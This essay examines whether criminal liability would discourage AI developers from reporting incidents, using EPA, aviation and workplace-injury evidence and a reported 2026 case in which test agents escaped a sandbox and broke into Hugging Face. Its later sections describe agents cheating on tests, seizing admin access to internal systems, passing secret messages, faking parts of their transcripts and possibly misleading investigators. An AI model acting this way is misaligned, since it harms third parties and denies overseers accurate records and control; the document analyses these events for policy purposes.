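Complaints about cases like this led the EPA to adopt its Audit Policy in 1995. The policy divides a fine into two parts, one that recovers what the company gained from the violation and one that reflects its seriousness. The EPA waives the second part if the company found the problem through systematic audits, reported it within 21 days, corrected it within 60 and took steps to prevent a repeat. If the company found the problem some other way, the EPA waives 75 percent of that part. On a $130,000 fine that includes $30,000 of gains, the company would pay $30,000 in the first case and $55,000 in the second.

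The EPA also gives "a loose assurance" that it won't refer a reported violation for prosecution, according to *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2007). Toffel and Short count nearly 3,500 facilities that disclosed violations from 1997 to 2003.

Most of the violations that companies disclosed under the EPA's Audit Policy were minor. Pfaff and colleagues compared violations in the policy's case files from 1994 to 1999 with those the EPA found by its usual methods. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5 percent of the disclosed violations but only 17 percent of the others. Of 600 disclosed violations in one EPA newsletter, 511 came from a single telephone company, GTE, which had not told local authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid. The fines the EPA proposed before any discount also suggest that the disclosed violations were less serious. Part of the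 difference arises because the policy excludes violations that caused serious harm or might have done so. An AI regulator that copied this exclusion would offer no leniency to a developer whose agent had broken into a hospital's computers.

Short and Toffel found in *Coerced Confessions* (2008) that facilities were more likely to disclose violations after a recent inspection or enforcement action, or after the EPA had singled out their industry for extra scrutiny. They were also more likely to do so when the law gave them immunity from prosecution for the violations they reported. Both results fit Kaplow and Shavell's model, because inspections make it riskier to stay silent and immunity makes reporting less risky.

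*Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment*, by contrast, found no evidence that inspections or enforcement led to more disclosures. It compared all 551 companies that used the Audit Policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with 551 that had not used it but had been caught breaking environmental law. The choice of comparison group may explain the result, because companies that had been caught had probably had more inspections than most, which would hide any increase in disclosures that inspections caused.

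Toffel and Short found that regulators inspected facilities less often after they disclosed violations, and that those facilities' compliance improved. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), the published version of their study, treats disclosure as a possible sign that a company polices itself well. Companies that were already improving may be the ones that disclose, so the policy may not have caused the improvement.

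### Air traffic controllers in Denmark and the Netherlands

The most cited evidence on prosecution comes from air traffic control. Until 2001, Danish controllers who reported letting two aircraft fly too close together risked punishment and bad publicity. A new law that year protected people who reported their own mistakes from prosecution and required officials to keep the reports confidential. It did not protect gross negligence or working under the influence of alcohol or drugs. Anyone who failed to report an incident could be fined.

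Naviair, the company that runs Danish air traffic control, received 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. These are Naviair's own figures, from an account by its employee Peter Majgård Nørbjerg, and later writers on aviation safety have repeated them. Naviair was also encouraging staff to report minor events that few would have written up before, so the increase doesn't show how many dangerous incidents had gone unreported. The increase also can't be attributed to immunity alone, because the duty to report and the promise of confidentiality began at the same time. The law closely resembles Kaplow and Shavell's design because it penalizes people who fail to report and imposes almost no penalty on those who report honestly.

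In the Netherlands the change went the other way. In December 1998 a Delta Air Lines jet abandoned its take-off at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport because a Boeing 747 was being towed across the runway in poor visibility. Nobody was hurt, but prosecutors charged three air traffic controllers. A court fined two of them in 2000. Two years later an appeal court found all three guilty but imposed no punishment.

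Controllers reportedly filed half as many incident reports in the year after the prosecution. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker, who has done much to spread this figure, took it from a 2002 article by Bert Ruitenberg, a Dutch controller, in the profession's magazine *The Controller*. Ruitenberg's profession had an obvious interest in the case, and the figure is usually quoted without the counts needed to judge whether chance could explain it. The fall could also mean that controllers stopped reporting trivial incidents but kept reporting dangerous ones.

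Neither country had a comparison group, and both figures come from people who favoured protecting those who report. Still, reporting rose sharply when one country removed the threat of prosecution and apparently fell when the Netherlands prosecuted. The Dutch case is especially relevant to AI because the penalties were tiny, so if the figure is right, the prospect of a trial was enough to deter people from reporting.

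### Hidden injuries in South Korea

People also hide accidents when nobody at the top is likely to face prison. Long before South Korea threatened chief executives with prison in 2022, many employers there paid injured workers privately so that they would not claim on the official insurance, a practice known as *gong-sang*. *Mining Hidden Knowledge About Illegal Compensation for Occupational Injury* (Min, Song and colleagues, 2019) reports that Korea's official rate of non-fatal injuries in 2014 was 0.53 percent, against an average of 2.7 percent across the mostly rich countries of the OECD. Yet Korea had the OECD's highest rate of workplace deaths. If its workers were really injured at the average rate, about four in five injuries were missing from the statistics. This is only a rough estimate, because countries define injuries differently.

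Min and colleagues also analysed 2,210 online questions to labour lawyers about *gong-sang* between 2006 and 2017. About 60 percent concerned the choice between a private payment and an insurance claim. The questions often mentioned injuries to hands, backs and knees, which an employer can hide far more easily than a death.

Min and colleagues write that employers left accidents unreported to avoid court proceedings, higher insurance premiums and, for construction firms, restrictions on government contracts. The Korea Economic Institute cites a 2016 report that many companies hid accidents to avoid fines and inspections. Some of the court proceedings could have been criminal, so the Korean evidence doesn't isolate the effect of fines. It does suggest that replacing prosecutions with fines would not by itself produce honest reports, because a company can lose a great deal of business without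 anyone being convicted.

### What AI developers have to report

California's SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. In the report, the developer must give the date, explain why the incident qualifies and describe it briefly. The public can't obtain the reports through the state's public records law.

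The duty to report covers only four kinds of incident. Three require actual harm, such as a death or injury after someone steals a model's weights or its developer loses control of it. In the fourth, a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, asked whether the Hugging Face break-in fitted the fourth category, which New York and Illinois define in the same words. It would have to pass three tests:

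- **Deception of the developer.** The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers. But Arnold and Llerena thought they might simply have used every available means to solve the task, and nothing public at that point showed whether they had tried to hide it.
- **An evaluation not designed to produce the deception.** The incident arguably passes, because OpenAI was testing hacking skills in a closed environment and had not planned an attack on a real company.
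- **Materially increased catastrophic risk.** This is the hardest to meet, because the break-in injured nobody and did limited financial damage, whereas the laws define a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

Arnold and Llerena concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the break-in. They wrote in July, before METR's investigators found that agents had tried to tamper with logs. That finding strengthens the case for deception but doesn't resolve the doubt about catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena also object that a developer often can't know whether an incident meets the tests for deception and catastrophic risk until someone has investigated it, and the report is supposed to make that investigation possible.

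LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the EU's requirement that companies report serious incidents also has important gaps, and that regulators need to interpret it broadly to hear about similar cases.

### What the developers disclosed anyway

Hugging Face published an account of the attack on 16 July and said it had reported the attack to law enforcement (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). Five days later, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents were responsible.

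Anthropic then reviewed its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff began on 23 July, stopped all hacking tests the same day and had identified three intrusions by the next. The review covered 141,006 test runs. In the most serious case, a model extracted passwords and reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. Anthropic notified the affected organisations on 27 July, and the two it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. It told the public three days later.

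That search was incomplete. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models that reached the open internet* reports that in August Anthropic discovered a fourth incident, which had happened in January. A law that punished only dishonest reports would not have uncovered it, because nobody at Anthropic knew there was anything to report.

Meta's disclosure was less clearly voluntary. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) dates it to 5 August, but Osmonbekov (2026) reported that the news site The Information broke the story on 6 August and that Meta then confirmed it. Irregular, the testing company that ran the evaluations in both the Anthropic and Meta cases, told Reuters that Meta's incident had the same cause as those Anthropic had already disclosed (The Star, 2026).

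The last column estimates how much of this the public would have learned if each disclosure had exposed staff to criminal charges. These estimates are inferences from who already knew what, not from evidence about the legal advice each company received.

| Disclosure | Who else knew | What would probably have been lost |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 21 July | Hugging Face and law enforcement | Much of the explanation, including how the agents cooperated, but probably not the break-in itself |
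| Anthropic, 30 July | Neither Irregular nor the two organisations Anthropic reached had noticed | Nearly everything, possibly including the decision to search |
| Meta, early August | Irregular and The Information's sources | Meta's confirmation and its promise of a full account, but probably not the story |

Prosecution would also have put OpenAI's cooperation with METR at risk, because engineers facing charges would have had good reason to refuse interviews. It would have put OpenAI's later admissions at risk too. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* lists several of them, including that agents had turned a German wiki into a secret message board and leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users.

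In a case like Anthropic's, a regulator might have to offer a large discount for reporting. If outsiders would have detected such an intrusion only 5 percent of the time, and the fine for hiding it was SB 53's maximum of $1 million, Kaplow and Shavell's rule would cap the fine for a reported intrusion at $50,000. If the penalty for concealment were much heavier, the regulator could also penalize reported failures more heavily.

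Slabe objects that a blog post, a commercial partnership and a self-audit are no substitute for accountability. The companies decided what to publish and how to describe it. Anthropic, for instance, judged its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to act as its developers intend. Arnold also said in a later statement published by LawAI that voluntary reports "have proven insufficient" and called for mandatory ones. He and Llerena point out that companies that volunteer information may attract more scrutiny than those that don't. OpenAI's admissions to investigators now form part of California's case against it, which could discourage other developers from making similar admissions.

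### Protecting the report but not the misconduct

Lawmakers have tried several ways to encourage honest reporting while keeping the power to punish. The simplest is to limit the use of reports to punish people. European aviation law generally bars disciplinary or legal action over unintentional violations that the authorities know about only because someone reported them. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct or a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk", and national criminal law can still apply. An AI law could draw a similar line between an engineer who misconfigured a sandbox and a manager who ignored warnings about it. But someone has to decide afterwards which side of the line a case falls on, so an employee who fears being on the wrong side may still keep quiet.

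Protecting companies that report their violations can also go too far. Some American states have passed laws that give companies immunity for violations they report, or that keep their internal audits out of court. Guerrero and Innes compared industries across the states from 1989 to 2003. Protection for audit documents and limited immunity tended to reduce toxic pollution, but sweeping immunity increased it, apparently because companies had less reason to prevent it. Kaplow and Shavell's model would predict this when r falls well below p × s. The finding is also the best evidence for granting an AI developer immunity only for the failures it reports and repairs.

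Aviation also separates accident investigation from punishment. Under international rules, an accident investigation aims to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame. In the United States, litigants can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in a suit for damages, although police and prosecutors can still gather their own evidence. METR's review of OpenAI resembled an accident investigation, but METR could not offer staff comparable legal protection. Arnold and Llerena suggest other measures for AI, such as accepting a brief notice while engineers are still containing an incident, and letting developers combine and anonymise some reports.

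The US Justice Department offers leniency to companies that report their own crimes. Under the policy its Criminal Division revised in May 2025, prosecutors decline to charge a company that reports its misconduct voluntarily, cooperates fully, fixes the problem and has no aggravating circumstances, such as especially serious or widespread wrongdoing. The company must still give up what it gained and compensate victims. A company that narrowly misses these conditions can avoid prosecution by signing an agreement, and its fine can be cut by up to 75 percent. In March 2026 the department adopted a similar policy for nearly all its corporate criminal cases, excluding antitrust.

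The policy largely solves the problem that a conviction can't be discounted, because it replaces the conviction with a payment. But it may be too generous. Suppose a developer saves $10 million by skipping tests and plans to confess only if something goes wrong. If it then has to pay back just the $10 million, skipping the tests has lost it only its legal bills and the cost of repairs.

However, the policy does little for the engineer. To earn full credit, the company has to tell prosecutors what it knows about the individuals involved, which may encourage its staff to keep quiet. The company also has to report to the department, so a public blog post wouldn't qualify, and it has to do so before it faces an investigation or the threat of exposure.

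### Who can refuse to answer

In the United States, the Fifth Amendment lets people refuse to give testimony that could incriminate them, but it does not give companies that right. OpenAI, for example, could not withhold its server logs from a grand jury on the ground that they were incriminating. The Supreme Court held in *Braswell v. United States* (1988) that the employee in charge of a company's records must hand them over even if they incriminate him, although prosecutors may not then tell the jury that he personally produced them. Messages that engineers wrote before the investigation also get little protection, because nobody compelled the engineers to write them.

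A developer therefore can't refuse to file an SB 53 report because it might be incriminating, but an engineer can refuse on that ground to explain the same incident to investigators. A private employer may still fire her for refusing to cooperate with its own inquiry. A jury in a criminal trial may not hold a defendant's silence against him, but in a civil case such as California's suit against OpenAI, a jury may in some circumstances count a witness's silence against the side she is connected with.

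Companies have somewhat more protection in Europe. In England they can claim the privilege against self-incrimination, although many regulatory statutes remove it and limit how prosecutors can use answers given under compulsion. In EU competition cases, a company must hand over documents and answer factual questions, but the European Commission can't make it admit a violation. Developers facing fines under the AI Act will probably argue for the same protection.

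If an employee refuses to talk, American prosecutors can grant her immunity and compel her to testify, but they then cannot use her words, or any evidence derived from them, against her. They can still prosecute her with other evidence if they prove that it came from an independent source, which can be very difficult. Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran-Contra affair, testified to Congress on television under immunity in 1987. An appeals court later set aside his convictions because his testimony might have influenced witnesses at his trial. An AI regulator could reduce that risk by having investigators copy and seal the logs and messages before anyone compels an engineer to explain them.

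## What a prosecutor would have to prove against an AI developer

Even with the logs and messages, a prosecutor must for most crimes prove a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind and, where the offence requires harm, that the act caused it. If she charges a company, she must also show that the law treats the act and the state of mind as the company's own. If a case requires all four, and she has an independent 80 percent chance of proving each, her chance of proving them all is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent.

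AI can make every element of a crime harder to prove. Existing crimes fit best when someone at the developer understood a specific danger or told a specific lie, and worst when an AI agent did something nobody there wanted.

### The act

An AI agent isn't a legal person, so it can't commit a crime. A prosecutor could argue that what the agents did to Hugging Face counts as OpenAI's act, or she could charge OpenAI and its staff for running the tests. The second approach is simpler, but no American statute clearly makes it a crime to run an unsafe test. Failing to stop the agents would normally be a crime only for someone who had a legal duty to stop them.

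The obvious law for the first approach is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking statute. Several of its offences require someone to "access" a computer without authorisation, and courts have only begun to decide who does that when an AI agent visits a website. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) describes an early ruling in Amazon's suit against Perplexity, whose agent acts on Amazon's site for customers. The appeals court thought Amazon was unlikely to win because the customer, not Perplexity, "accessed" Amazon's computers.

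That reasoning protects a developer whose customers direct its agents, but it helps less when the developer directs them itself in a test. However, OpenAI's staff told the agents to attack test programs, not Hugging Face, so it isn't clear that the staff "accessed" Hugging Face.

### The state of mind

The law does not recognise an AI agent as having a guilty mind, so the prosecutor has to prove that a person had one. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), three lawyers at Ballard Spahr, say they think the CFAA might still apply to a case like OpenAI's. They point to a provision on people who access a computer without authorisation and "recklessly" cause damage, and argue that running a capable hacking model with its safeguards off and a route to the internet could count as reckless.

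A prosecutor can rely on recklessness only for the damage and must still prove that the access was intentional. Cohen and colleagues cite the case of Robert Morris, a graduate student who in 1988 released a self-copying program that spread through university and military computers. The appeals court held that intending the program to enter the computers was enough, even though Morris had not meant to crash them. Nobody has shown that anyone at OpenAI wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face. Britain's Computer Misuse Act may leave a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* raises the question of whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause cyber harm should be an offence.

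In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to prioritise CFAA cases against people who use AI to break into computers. The order may lead prosecutors to open more cases, but they must still prove every element of the crime.

Other offences, such as manslaughter, require only recklessness or gross negligence. For recklessness, the prosecutor has to show that a defendant was aware of a substantial risk of roughly the thing that happened. This is hard when even the developer can't reliably predict what a model will do. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a guide for lawyers, draws on three American cases to show how specific the awareness may need to be:

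- **Ford.** Indiana charged the company with reckless homicide after three people died when the fuel tank of a Ford Pinto caught fire. Prosecutors argued that executives knew of the design flaw and chose to save money. The jury acquitted Ford in 1980.
- **Uber.** One of its self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company and charged the backup driver, who had been streaming a television show.
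- **Marjorie Knoller.** Her dogs killed a neighbour in San Francisco after about 30 incidents in which they had been out of control or had threatened people or other dogs. She had ignored repeated advice to muzzle and train them. A jury convicted her of murder, and the courts eventually upheld the verdict.

The judge in the Ford case excluded most of the company's internal documents because they concerned earlier model years. An AI developer could make the same objection to test results from an earlier model. Knoller, by contrast, had received many warnings about the same two dogs. California alleges that OpenAI admitted more than 80 containment failures. That admission would help prove recklessness only if some of the failures came before the July tests and the people who approved those tests knew about them.

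### Causation

Where a crime requires harm, the prosecutor usually has to show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's act and that it was a foreseeable result. If another person freely decides to commit a crime, courts often treat that decision, rather than the defendant's act, as the legal cause of the harm. This is a serious obstacle to prosecuting a developer when a user asks its chatbot for advice and then attacks someone.

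No user's actions came between OpenAI's conduct and what happened to Hugging Face, but other causes did. The agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw while working on ExploitGym, a test that required them to break into programs using particular vulnerabilities. According to Wijk and colleagues, the test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs can't be broken into in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI's lawyers would have a weak argument if they called the flaw an unforeseeable accident, because the purpose of the test was to find out whether agents could exploit software flaws.

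Lawyers for a developer might also argue that the AI agents' own decisions broke the chain of causation. California has barred a version of this defence. Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) reads the state's statute as directly rejecting the idea that an AI's autonomy breaks the chain of accountability. But the statute refers to harm to a plaintiff, a term from civil suits, so a criminal court would have to reach the same conclusion independently.

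### Attributing a crime to a company

American federal courts hold companies responsible for crimes their employees commit at work under a rule called *respondeat superior*. The Supreme Court applied it to crimes in 1909, when it upheld the conviction of the New York Central railroad for paying illegal rebates to favoured customers. The employee can be junior, can have disobeyed instructions, and need only have intended in part to benefit the company. But the employee must have committed a crime, and as Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* points out, an AI has no intent in the usual legal sense.

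English prosecutors have traditionally had to prove that the crime was committed by someone more senior, typically a director, who embodied the company's "directing mind and will". Since December 2023 a company has also been guilty of an economic crime, such as fraud, if a senior manager commits it while acting within his authority. A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in running the whole company or a substantial part of it. The Crime and Policing Bill contained a clause to extend the 2023 rule to all crimes. The head of a developer's testing programme might well count as a senior manager, but he would have to commit the crime himself.

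Safety decisions at a developer usually involve many people, and each may know only part of the danger. Suppose an engineer knows that the sandbox has a connection to outside software. A researcher knows that agents in this kind of test often stray from their assigned targets. A security analyst knows that agents broke into an internal system last week. The manager who approves the next test knows none of this. Approving the test would be reckless for someone who knew all three facts, but nobody involved did, so no individual is reckless.

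Some American lawyers would solve this by adding up what all the employees know, an idea called collective knowledge. It comes mainly from a 1987 case against the Bank of New England, which had failed to report a customer's large cash withdrawals. An appeals court approved a jury instruction that the bank knew everything its employees knew between them. But in 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. rejected the idea in a civil fraud case, and English courts have refused to combine several people's faults into one corporate crime. Some lawyers also read the Bank of New England case more narrowly, as one in which the bank deliberately avoided learning the truth. Even at its broadest, the doctrine combines employees' knowledge but not their intentions, so it would not establish the intentional access that the CFAA requires.

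The responsible corporate officer doctrine of *Dotterweich* and *Park* sometimes allows prosecutors to convict an executive without proving that he knew of the violation. John Park ran a national supermarket chain. Federal inspectors told him about rats in a Baltimore warehouse, he left the problem to subordinates, and the rats were still there at the next inspection. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction and $250 fine. Under the same doctrine, two executives of an Iowa egg producer each received three months in jail after a salmonella outbreak in 2010.

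The responsible corporate officer doctrine would suit AI developers in some ways, because it was meant for large organisations that handle dangerous products. But it requires that the company has committed a crime, and it applies mainly under food and drug law and under pollution statutes that mention responsible officers. SB 53 and the RAISE Act create no crimes, so prosecutors could not use the doctrine to charge an executive over a company's violation of either law.

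None of these rules, then, clearly covers the break-in if no employee intended it.

### Treating the AI as an employee

The law professor Mihailis Diamantis has proposed extending *respondeat superior* to AI systems. According to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Corporate Crime Escape Hatch*, he worries that companies will become increasingly immune from liability as they hand work from employees to algorithms. For example, a bank can be guilty of a crime if its traders manipulate a market, but it may not be if it replaces them with software that learns to do the same thing.

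Diamantis (2021), in *Algorithms Acting Badly*, looks to corporate law to address the problem that the law treats only people as capable of acting. Diamantis (2022), in *Employed Algorithms*, turns that approach into a test. A company "employs" an algorithm if it substantially controls the algorithm and substantially benefits from it. If such an algorithm causes criminal or civil harm, the company should be liable as if a human employee had caused it.

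It is unclear how this test would apply to OpenAI. The company built the agents, chose their tools and could shut them down, which looks like substantial control, but it had lost control of the conduct at issue. Benefit is also uncertain, because OpenAI benefits from accurate tests and agents that cheat make them less accurate. A court would have to decide whether the company must control and benefit from the system in general or must control and benefit from the particular act. Similarly, if a salesman hacks a rival firm to improve his own performance review, his employer can argue that he wasn't acting for its benefit.

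Slabe calls the proposal elegant but objects that it ignores the company's precautions, so a careful developer would be as guilty as a careless one of whatever their agents did. It also leaves the agent without a state of mind. Diamantis would infer one from patterns of harmful conduct, but Slabe doubts that prosecutors could easily prove a pattern. Finally, prosecutors would still have to fit the agent's conduct to the elements of a crime written for humans. The offence Slabe proposes avoids these problems by requiring prosecutors to prove only harm and making the company prove its precautions.

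The control test may also give a company a reason to supervise its systems less, because it makes the company liable for systems it controls closely. Courts could prevent this by asking how much control the company could have exercised, but that would make the test broader and less predictable.

Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* (2026) that proving intent is less of a problem than it looks, because legal intent has never depended only on what someone was actually thinking. Courts infer it from conduct and impute it to companies, and existing rules can already attribute an AI's conduct to the people behind it. This argument is persuasive for contracts, where the law mainly needs to know who is bound, but less so for crimes, because American courts traditionally resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. Diamantis's *Vicarious Liability for AI* (2023)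 sets out criteria for any rule that makes companies answer for their algorithms and finds that most available models fail them.

### Four industrial prosecutions

Prosecutors have long faced some of these problems with dangerous industries. Four well-known American cases show what juries and judges made of the evidence.

| Case | Main charges | Main evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepwater Horizon oil rig, 2010 (11 deaths) | Manslaughter and negligent pollution, against two BP supervisors | They accepted a pressure test that should have warned them of a leaking well | The manslaughter charges collapsed; one man pleaded guilty to a minor pollution offence and got probation, and a jury acquitted the other |
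| Upper Big Branch coal mine, 2010 (29 deaths) | Conspiracy to break safety rules, and deceiving regulators and investors, against Don Blankenship, chief executive of Massey Energy | Phone calls he had recorded, frequent production reports and internal safety warnings | Guilty of conspiring to break safety rules, with one year in prison; acquitted of deception |
| W. R. Grace's mine at Libby, Montana | Knowingly endangering people with asbestos, conspiracy and obstruction, against the company and several managers | Internal studies and memos going back decades | No convictions |
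| Volkswagen diesel cars, 2015 | Conspiracy, obstruction and false statements, against the company | Software that cut emissions only during official tests, and evidence from insiders | The company pleaded guilty and paid a criminal fine of $2.8 billion |

The BP supervisors, Robert Kaluza and Donald Vidrine, each faced 22 manslaughter counts, two for every death. Half of these fell under an old law on the crews of ships and required only ordinary negligence. A judge dismissed those counts because the law did not cover the two men, who were in charge of drilling rather than operating the vessel, and an appeals court agreed. Prosecutors later dropped the other half, which required gross negligence. BP itself had already pleaded guilty to 11 counts under the law on ships' crews.

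The Grace prosecution shows that strong evidence of knowledge may not be enough to convict. The company's staff had known for years that asbestos in the mine's ore was making workers ill. But the mine closed in 1990, the year Congress made it a crime to endanger people knowingly through air pollution, so prosecutors had to link the danger to what Grace did afterwards. The judge also found that prosecutors had withheld evidence about an important witness. In 2009 the jury acquitted the company and the three managers still on trial.

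Blankenship is the exception among the safety cases. He closely followed output and safety violations at his mines, and prosecutors argued that he treated fines as cheaper than compliance. They had to prove that he conspired to wilfully break safety rules, but not that he caused the explosion. The conspiracy was a misdemeanour, though, with a maximum sentence of one year.

Supporters of the middle position might expect lies to be easier to prove than recklessness, but the record is mixed. The Volkswagen case seems to support them. The software had no innocent explanation, and employees had deleted files when they expected an order to preserve them. Two employees went to prison in the United States, one of them for seven years, and a German court convicted four more former managers of fraud in 2025. But Blankenship's jury convicted him on a safety charge and acquitted him of deceiving investors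 about Massey's compliance. Grace defeated the obstruction charges too. Another jury acquitted David Rainey, a BP executive accused of lying about how fast oil was leaking from the well.

The type of lie seems to matter. Massey had told investors that it strove to follow the rules, and the charge against Rainey concerned estimates, which are open to honest disagreement. Prosecutors did better with acts that left little room for interpretation. The security chief at Upper Big Branch got three years, three times Blankenship's sentence, for lying to investigators and trying to have records destroyed. The falsehood in Cruise's crash report was also clear, because a video showed what the report had left out.

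These four famous cases suggest that an AI developer would be much easier to convict for deleting a log or altering a test score than for promising to take safety seriously. The allegation that OpenAI disclosed only 27 of more than 80 incidents would be harder to prosecute than the first kind of case and easier than the second, because the two totals may rest on different definitions of an incident. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, however, and companies often plead guilty for reasons other than the strength of the evidence.

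### The evidence in an AI case

A case about recklessness would depend mostly on the developer's own records.

| Evidence | How it could show knowledge | What the defence might reply |
|---|---|---|
| Training logs | The model had already cheated or escaped during training | Nobody had read that part of the logs |
| Agent logs and alerts | They fix when the escape began and whether anyone received a warning | The alert was one of thousands, or didn't reach the people who made the decision |
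| Evaluation results | Staff had measured the dangerous tendency before the test | The result concerned an earlier model or a milder behaviour |
| Internal warnings | A named person understood the danger on a particular date | The warning was vague, or others reasonably disagreed with it |
| Records of approval | A manager accepted the risk and chose the safeguards | The record shows that he weighed the risk carefully |
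| Published safety framework | The company had identified the risk and promised a specific safeguard | The promise was general, and the company kept to a reasonable reading of it |

Internal warnings will probably matter most because they connect a particular danger to a particular person. A safety framework can't show what a manager was thinking at the time, but it makes it harder for the company to claim it never considered the risk. If the company promises in its framework to run hacking tests without internet access, and an approval record shows that someone allowed a connection, the two documents together are stronger evidence than either alone.

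Cohen and colleagues advise developers to document every decision to reduce safeguards, including the risk assessment and the names of those who approved the decision. A prosecutor could use these records to convict a reckless manager, and an honest manager could use them as a defense. Developers could also start producing defensive paperwork, as Korean companies did after 2022.

The METR report gives an idea of where prosecutors might look in the OpenAI case. Wijk and colleagues describe this sequence:

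1. On 26 June, agents found a way to gain full administrator access to Artifactory, the internal store from which they downloaded software. Agents were also using it to leave each other messages.
2. On 4 July, the agents' heavy use of Artifactory caused an outage, and a security investigation began the next day.
3. OpenAI paused a number of tests while it dealt with the flaw that had given agents administrator access. On 6 July it switched to a fresh copy of Artifactory, which erased the messages.
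4. On 7 July, OpenAI approved a restart.
5. By the following afternoon, agents were communicating through Artifactory again. On 11 July they attacked Hugging Face.

If the people who approved the restart knew that agents had taken over an internal system and were using it to coordinate, they knew of a danger much like the one that followed. If they thought the repair had removed the danger, they weren't consciously disregarding it, and the most serious charge would be negligence. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate what the approvers knew or believed, because OpenAI's own investigation was outside the scope of their work.

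The ExploitGym paper of May 2026, which had a co-author from OpenAI, also contained a warning of sorts. As the blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* points out, the paper recorded agents straying from the vulnerabilities they were supposed to exploit. GPT-5.5 succeeded 210 times, but 90 of these successes didn't count because it had used some other flaw. This makes cheating foreseeable, but it is weaker evidence that agents would break into another company, and a different model made up about 95 percent of the attackers.

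Many of the agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task. Under existing law, a prosecutor could use that reasoning only to help prove what happened, because an AI agent's awareness doesn't count as an employee's. Under Diamantis's proposal, the reasoning might become evidence of the company's own state of mind.

Defence lawyers would also attack the reliability of the logs. Wijk and colleagues estimate that in about 7 percent of the transcripts they studied, agents had successfully faked part of the record by making it look as if they had run a different command. The fakes they found were small and easy to spot, and they saw no sign that agents had edited logs afterwards but couldn't rule it out. OpenAI reported that agents also compromised its infrastructure between 13 and 19 July, which might have given them new ways to tamper with the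 logs.

### What an investigation takes

Wijk and colleagues had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 very long transcripts to examine. They used an estimated $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. That is about $300 per transcript, although some of the credits went to experiments. The figure excludes the investigators' time and the work of OpenAI's staff.

Even then, the investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, whose errors they sometimes missed for a while. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues couldn't rule out that it had misled them. A public report can be useful despite that caveat, but in a criminal trial the defence would use it to argue for reasonable doubt, so people would need to check every passage the prosecution relied on.

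A full investigation would be much larger, and METR thinks it could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Investigators would want to run all the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier incidents. Ideally, they would also retrain models without parts of the data to see what caused the behaviour.

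Prosecutors wouldn't need all of this, because a criminal court mainly needs to know what people at the company did and understood, while METR wants to know why the agents misbehaved. A prosecutor could prove that a manager lied about an escape without explaining why the agent escaped. To prove recklessness, she would probably need at least the search for earlier incidents, because it would show what the manager could have known.

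### Criminal investigations now open

Florida's investigation of OpenAI concerns a user's crime. Prosecutors say a student killed two people and injured six at Florida State University in April 2025. Collins reports in *Could AI creators finally face criminal charges* that the student had allegedly exchanged messages with ChatGPT about weapons, ammunition, and when and where to attack. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, said that if ChatGPT were a person, his office would charge it with homicide. He has also said he could consider charges against OpenAI or its employees. OpenAI says ChatGPT is not responsible for the crime.

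To convict the company of helping the gunman, prosecutors would generally have to show that someone there meant to assist the crime. Just Security contrasts two federal cases. FedEx kept delivering for online pharmacies after officials repeatedly warned it that some were selling drugs illegally. But it had given them the same service as its other customers, and prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial. Executives of Backpage, a classified advertising site, had edited prostitution adverts to disguise them and coached the advertisers. Two pleaded guilty and a jury convicted three others, though not on every charge. A general-purpose chatbot looks more like FedEx's service. In August 2025 a senior Justice Department official said that developers of neutral tools who have no criminal intent generally shouldn't be held responsible for other people's misuse, although this doesn't bind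 Florida.

Two law professors quoted by Collins doubt the prosecution's chances. Matthew Tokson of the University of Utah thinks a convincing case would probably need internal documents showing that the company knew of the risk of deadly misuse and didn't take it seriously enough. He expects the evidence would have to be overwhelming and considers civil suits more promising. Brandon Garrett of Duke University stresses the heavier burden of proof in a criminal case and thinks an employee could be implicated only indirectly, if at all. Collins also reports that the most likely charges, for negligence or recklessness, are generally misdemeanours, although manslaughter by culpable negligence is a felony in Florida. Tokson adds that even a conviction with a moderate penalty would badly damage the company's reputation and could scare investors.

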